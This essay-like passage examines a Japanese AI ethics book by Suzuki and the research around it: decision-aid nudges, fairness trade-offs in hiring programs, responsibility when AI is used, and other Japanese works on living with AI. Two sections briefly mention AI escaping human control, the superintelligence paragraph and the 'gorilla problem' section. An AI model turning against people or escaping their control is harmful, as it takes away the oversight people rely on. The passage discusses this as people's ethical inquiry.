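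### Creativity and understanding

Ryo Uehara, the other member of the virtue group, works on intellectual virtues, the good qualities of a thinker. He regards creativity as one of them in a broad sense, and in 2019 he gave talks on whether a machine could have it. The answer depends largely on what an intellectual virtue is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some count any stable ability that reliably leads to truth, even good eyesight, and it is easy to see how a machine could have one. Others require a motive such as curiosity or love of truth, so on their view a program could produce original results and still not be creative in the relevant sense.

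The annual report also lists a 2021 paper in which Uehara asks whether AI will separate science from human beings. Scientists usually want to understand why something happens as well as predict it. If a network predicts well but nobody can understand how, science might keep succeeding while people understand less of it.

Masaaki Imaizumi's chapter, to which Suzuki's introduction directs readers for the theory of deep networks, is closely related to this subject. People used deep learning successfully before they could explain why it worked, just as engineers built steam engines long before physicists worked out thermodynamics. Understanding can come later, as long as people still want it and have the training to look for it. Uehara is also interested in that training, and in 2020 published a book of exercises that takes readers from critical to scientific thinking.

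### Decision aids and well-being

The most direct objection to the idea that adding abilities improves a life applies to Suzuki's nudge agent, the program that lays out every option in a decision. The final report warns that, besides overloading people with information, the agent could steer them in a particular direction and so damage their autonomy. Even an honest designer's program could do this, because it has to list one option first and choose words to describe each, and both the order and the wording can influence the choice.

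Reducing either danger increases the other. A designer can prevent overload by showing three options instead of thirty, but then the program's selection determines which 27 the user won't consider. Showing all thirty limits that influence but brings back the overload.

Wesugi recommends nudges as a remedy for excessive use, for example to help people exercise regularly or give up smoking. This conflicts less with Suzuki's warning than it seems to, because someone who wants to stop smoking and asks a program for reminders has chosen what it steers them toward. Tachibana's safeguards fit this case well, since the user knows the goal, agrees to it and can switch the program off. They don't address overload, because a person can freely agree to use a program that doesn't mislead them and still find its advice bewildering.

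Questions like these led the project to take up well-being, which was not in its original plan. Suzuki edited a journal issue on the subject and concluded that philosophers had mostly analysed what well-being is and had paid too little attention to what increases it in people's lives. The final report names a stronger sense of connection with people far away as one possible benefit of information technology. The annual report for 2020 says that existing theories of well-being are not enough for judging a society full of such technology, and that people need a way to discuss which values should matter most.

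Before a decision aid can shorten a list of treatments, someone has to learn from the patient what matters most to them. A patient who wants above all to stay at home may need to hear about only two treatments out of a dozen.

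## The ethical questions the book sets aside, and its place in Japanese AI ethics

Suzuki covers five much-discussed ethical questions in about two pages of his introduction, then leaves them to other authors. One is who is responsible when a program that narrows down a patient's treatments leaves out the right one.

### Five familiar questions

Three of the questions concern systems that people already use or are developing. Suzuki asks how safe self-driving cars have to be, how engineers can make them that safe, and who is responsible for an accident. The second question is about bias. In his example, women and minorities lack access to a proper education, and a hiring program that learns from their society's past data may rate them poorly. The third is about the opacity of deep networks, which he thinks could cause serious problems when people use the networks for important decisions.

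Suzuki treats job loss as a longer-term problem. Optimists expect AI to free people from labour for the first time in history, while pessimists expect many people to lose their jobs and income. Earlier changes in industry also destroyed jobs, but he thinks AI could be fundamentally different because it might take over almost every kind of work. Superintelligence is an even more distant problem. The strength of existing shogi and Go programs suggests that a future system might surpass people in general intelligence, and people might be unable to control it if it turned against them. Suzuki reports the pessimists' conclusion that nobody should build such a system or do research that leads to one, but he doesn't say whether he agrees.

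In his footnotes, Suzuki recommends *AI Ethics*, by Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology in Vienna, for the ethical questions in general. It also covers privacy and climate change, which aren't on Suzuki's list. On jobs he recommends the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. The philosopher Minao Kukita (2017) explains in *人工知能の倫理* ("The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence"), a survey for Japan's communications ministry, that the two economists oppose a basic income because work gives people pride and companionship as well as money. They prefer a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes but keeps an incentive to work. If they are right, freedom from labour would be a less certain benefit than the optimists think.

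### The questions in between

Suzuki left these questions out because others were already debating them, and turned to the neglected ones between the near-term and the long-term. Job loss is hard to classify this way. The project's final report lists it with superintelligence among the long-term, hypothetical problems, but economists in the same funding programme were already collecting data on it. In the programme's booklet, Daiji Kawaguchi says that industrial robots have tended to increase employment in the surrounding area, though he did not yet consider the result final. Isamu Yamamoto criticises a well-known forecast that machines could replace 47% of jobs, and cites an estimate by OECD researchers of around 10%. His surveys found that people in workplaces with AI were more satisfied with their work, but he also found that some people felt uncomfortable working with AI, as if it were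 using them. Their complaint is about how employers use a tool, which is the book's own subject. AI agents now do well enough on the Remote Labor Index that job loss is hard to call hypothetical.

A more serious difficulty is that the questions in between are partly ethical. A program that ranks applicants for a manager is already a tool. Anyone who advises the manager on how to use it needs a view on whether the ranking is fair and who is responsible if it isn't.

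Makoto Usami, a legal philosopher at Kyoto University, gives a similar case in the booklet. He distinguishes responsibility for an outcome from the responsibility that comes with a role, such as a judge's or a doctor's. The first kind is at issue in the familiar puzzle of a self-driving car that keeps learning after it leaves the factory and then causes an accident. Usami worries more about roles, partly because people expect self-driving cars to become safer quickly. A program might draft a court's judgment for a human judge to check, and it isn't clear that the parties, or society as a whole, would accept the result. Answering this practical question about using a tool requires a view of what a judge owes the parties.

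Suzuki's decision to set aside fairness and responsibility makes sense in a short book, but these questions are hard to separate from his subject. He wants to know how people should use AI to make society better, and a better society is partly a matter of fairness and responsibility.

### Faults that come from people

Suzuki came closest to a reply in June 2021, as a discussant at an online symposium on fairness and transparency. According to the final report, he argued that discussions of opacity and bias should separate the problems that come from people from those that come from the AI itself. In the hiring example, the program learned an inequality that society had caused, whereas an adversarial example exploits a fault in the network itself. Philosophers interested in what is special about AI could then concentrate on the second kind of problem and leave the first to people who study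 discrimination.

The distinction is useful for finding a remedy, since better training methods won't improve a country's schools. It is less useful to the manager, who has to decide what to do with the ranking now. Even if the program itself has no faults, the manager still has to decide what is fair.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 60 are qualified in the first group but 30 in the second, which had worse schools. A perfect program accepts exactly the qualified people, so it accepts 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. It satisfies a standard called equalized odds, under which qualified applicants have the same chance of being accepted in both groups, and so do unqualified ones. But it fails statistical parity, which requires it to accept the same share of each group.

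No useful program could meet both standards here. If it accepts a share *a* of the qualified applicants and *b* of the unqualified, it accepts 0.6*a* + 0.4*b* of the first group and 0.3*a* + 0.7*b* of the second. These shares are equal only if *a* = *b*, in which case being qualified makes no difference to an applicant's chances.

Someone therefore has to decide whether to treat equally qualified people alike or to offset the effects of unequal schooling. Suzuki could fairly answer that employers face the same choice without AI, but an employer who uses a program has to choose before it ranks anyone, and then applies that choice to every applicant. Advice on using the program can hardly avoid the subject.

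### Gorillas and King Midas

The project group did consider the loss of control over AI. In July 2021 it held an online workshop for about 25 people on the risks of AI design and whether they can be solved. The workshop's title mentioned two problems associated with Stuart Russell, whose textbook with Norvig the group had been reading.

The **gorilla problem** is about losing control to something more intelligent. Humans and gorillas have a common ancestor, but what happens to gorillas now depends largely on what humans do. If people build machines more intelligent than themselves, they could end up in the gorillas' position. The **King Midas problem** is about giving a machine the wrong goal. In the Greek myth, Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He got exactly what he asked for and could no longer eat or drink.

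Only the gorilla problem requires superintelligence. An employer already has Midas's problem if it tells a hiring program to find people like those it promoted in the past, because the program may reproduce the firm's prejudices along with its good decisions. A badly chosen goal can cause both a near-term injustice and a distant catastrophe, which is another reason to doubt Suzuki's sorting.

Ryo Saegusa, of the Kanagawa Institute of Technology, spoke at the workshop about the risks and returns of AI from a developer's point of view. Kiyotaka Naoe, a philosopher at Tohoku University who led the Japanese translation of Coeckelbergh's book, spoke about multistability, the idea that one technology can settle into different uses in different settings. The final report concludes that people's relationship with a technology is therefore unlikely to stay as its designer planned, and adds that designers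 have to take account of the varied and accidental circumstances of each use.

Multistability is a problem for the tool view. A company may introduce a program to help recruiters read applications, and a year later the recruiters, who are short of time, may simply accept its ranking. They would then be using the program as a substitute for their own judgment, although it was designed as a complement. Multistability is less relevant to the gorilla problem, where people worry more about what the machine will do than about its users' habits.

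### Other Japanese works on living with AI

Suzuki's title is almost the same as the subtitle of an earlier book, *AI shakai no arukikata* ("A Traveler's Guide to the AI Society"), which is "How should we deal with AI?" (Ema, 2019). Arisa Ema, who studies the relationship between science and society at the University of Tokyo, takes nearly the opposite approach to Suzuki's. Suzuki begins by separating two conceptions of AI, while Ema declines to give a single definition because the word's vagueness lets engineers, officials and businesspeople all talk about AI in their own terms. She describes what each group hopes for and fears, and links the chapters with a short story about a group travelling among these communities.

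Without a definition, people can agree that "AI" should be safe while thinking of quite different machines. But Suzuki's two categories leave out a distinction that Ema discusses at some length, between a technology's users and its non-users. For example, a hiring program extends the abilities of the employer who uses it, while the applicant doesn't use it and may not know that it exists.

Four months before Suzuki's collection appeared, the B'AI Global Forum, a research group at the University of Tokyo, published *AI Kara Yomitoku Shakai* (2023) ("Understanding AI in Society"), which is about this kind of power. Its contributors examine subjects such as labour, reproductive medicine and the media. They consider both the visible power of, for example, governments and large companies, and power so embedded in ordinary habits that it is hard to tell who exercises it. They don't reject AI tools,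 and suggest that people could use them to correct prejudice. Their approach helps readers question who "we" refers to in Suzuki's title, since the people who choose a tool are often not the people it affects.

Kukita's survey contains the most direct challenge to the comparison of AI with fire or cars. He rejects the common claim that technology is neutral and only its users are good or bad. Engineers value efficiency, control and whatever they can measure, and in his view the spread of technology pushes aside values that don't fit, such as what is unique to one person or one occasion. Suzuki doesn't claim that tools are neutral, and his view that AI does best with precisely stated goals supports Kukita's point. A school that buys an AI system has a reason to redefine good teaching as something measurable, such as test results, even if nobody there intended to change its aims.

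Kukita also discusses emotional labour, which Suzuki's five questions leave out. This is work in which people have to manage their own feelings, as nurses and teachers do. He expects automation to spread to this work, and then to relations between friends and within families. In the programme's booklet, the physician Seiji Bito suggests that a computer could collect a patient's medical history faster and more completely than a doctor, but that doctors will still have to help patients with their fears and doubts.

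The contrast between replacing people and extending their abilities was familiar in Japan before Suzuki's project began. Kukita summarises a book by the American journalist John Markoff, available in Japanese from 2016, in which Markoff divides the history of computing along these lines and recommends using AI as a colleague. Satoshi Kurihara, in *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* ("What Lies Behind AI Threat Arguments, and the Coexistence of People and AI"), also distinguishes tool-type from autonomous AI. He reviews fears about bias, jobs and weapons, then looks for a way for people and AI to live together. Suzuki mainly added a philosophical argument for the contrast, which includes an analysis of general intelligence and the frame problem.

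Other Japanese philosophers wanted people to have a closer relationship with AI than they have with a tool. Yasuo Deguchi published *AI親友論* ("AI as a Best Friend") in the same month as Suzuki's collection. Kyoto University, where he teaches, presents the book as an alternative to a debate in which AI becomes either humanity's master or its slave. In 2024 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence published *人工知能と哲学と四つの問い* ("Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy: Four Fundamental Questions"), on what communication, consciousness, society and the real world are "for artificial intelligence". Its questions reverse Suzuki's perspective, which starts from what AI is for people. The society's editors also paired humanities scholars with AI researchers, for example the philosopher Shigeru Taguchi with the roboticist Jun Tani. JST's panel had found too little of this exchange in Suzuki's project.

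In its summary in the National Diet Library's record, the publisher describes the book as a move from seeing AI as an agent to seeing it as a tool. Suzuki makes the weaker claim that the tool view matters most "for now". Published reviews are hard to find, so it is difficult to tell how readers received the collection. The scarcity of reviews is weak evidence about its influence, though, since scholars can cite or teach a book that nobody has reviewed.

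### *Najimi* and responsibility

The programme that funded Suzuki's project had a different ideal. Its keyword was *najimi* (なじみ), which here means that people and machines grow accustomed to one another. In the programme's booklet, Jiro Kokuryo writes that he wants them to cooperate and develop together rather than be master and servant. This is the background to his idea that people and machines can form a new subject. He acknowledges that this won't happen by itself and requires rules for developing and using machines, as well as better understanding among the people who use them.

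Kokuryo says that Western discussions tend to focus on whether AI takes jobs, whereas *najimi* leads people to ask how machines change a community's division of labour and the quality of its work. The second question is better for studying Yamamoto's uncomfortable workers. But Markoff's book shows that the contrast with the West is exaggerated.

*Najimi* also accounts for how long use changes people, as it changed Kubo's shogi players, but it makes responsibility harder to explain. In the traditional view Ito describes, people control tools, and only people take responsibility. The tool view keeps this arrangement, so there is always someone to hold responsible, usually the user. But a joint subject made up of a doctor and a program can't pay damages or lose its licence, so a court would have to separate the two again.

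But the tool view can make the user's responsibility look simpler than it is. Kukita argues that it is wrong to hold people heavily responsible when a machine has reduced their autonomy. If a hospital gives a doctor ten seconds to check each of a program's readings and the doctor misses a tumour, calling the program a tool puts the blame on the doctor, even though the hospital set the pace.
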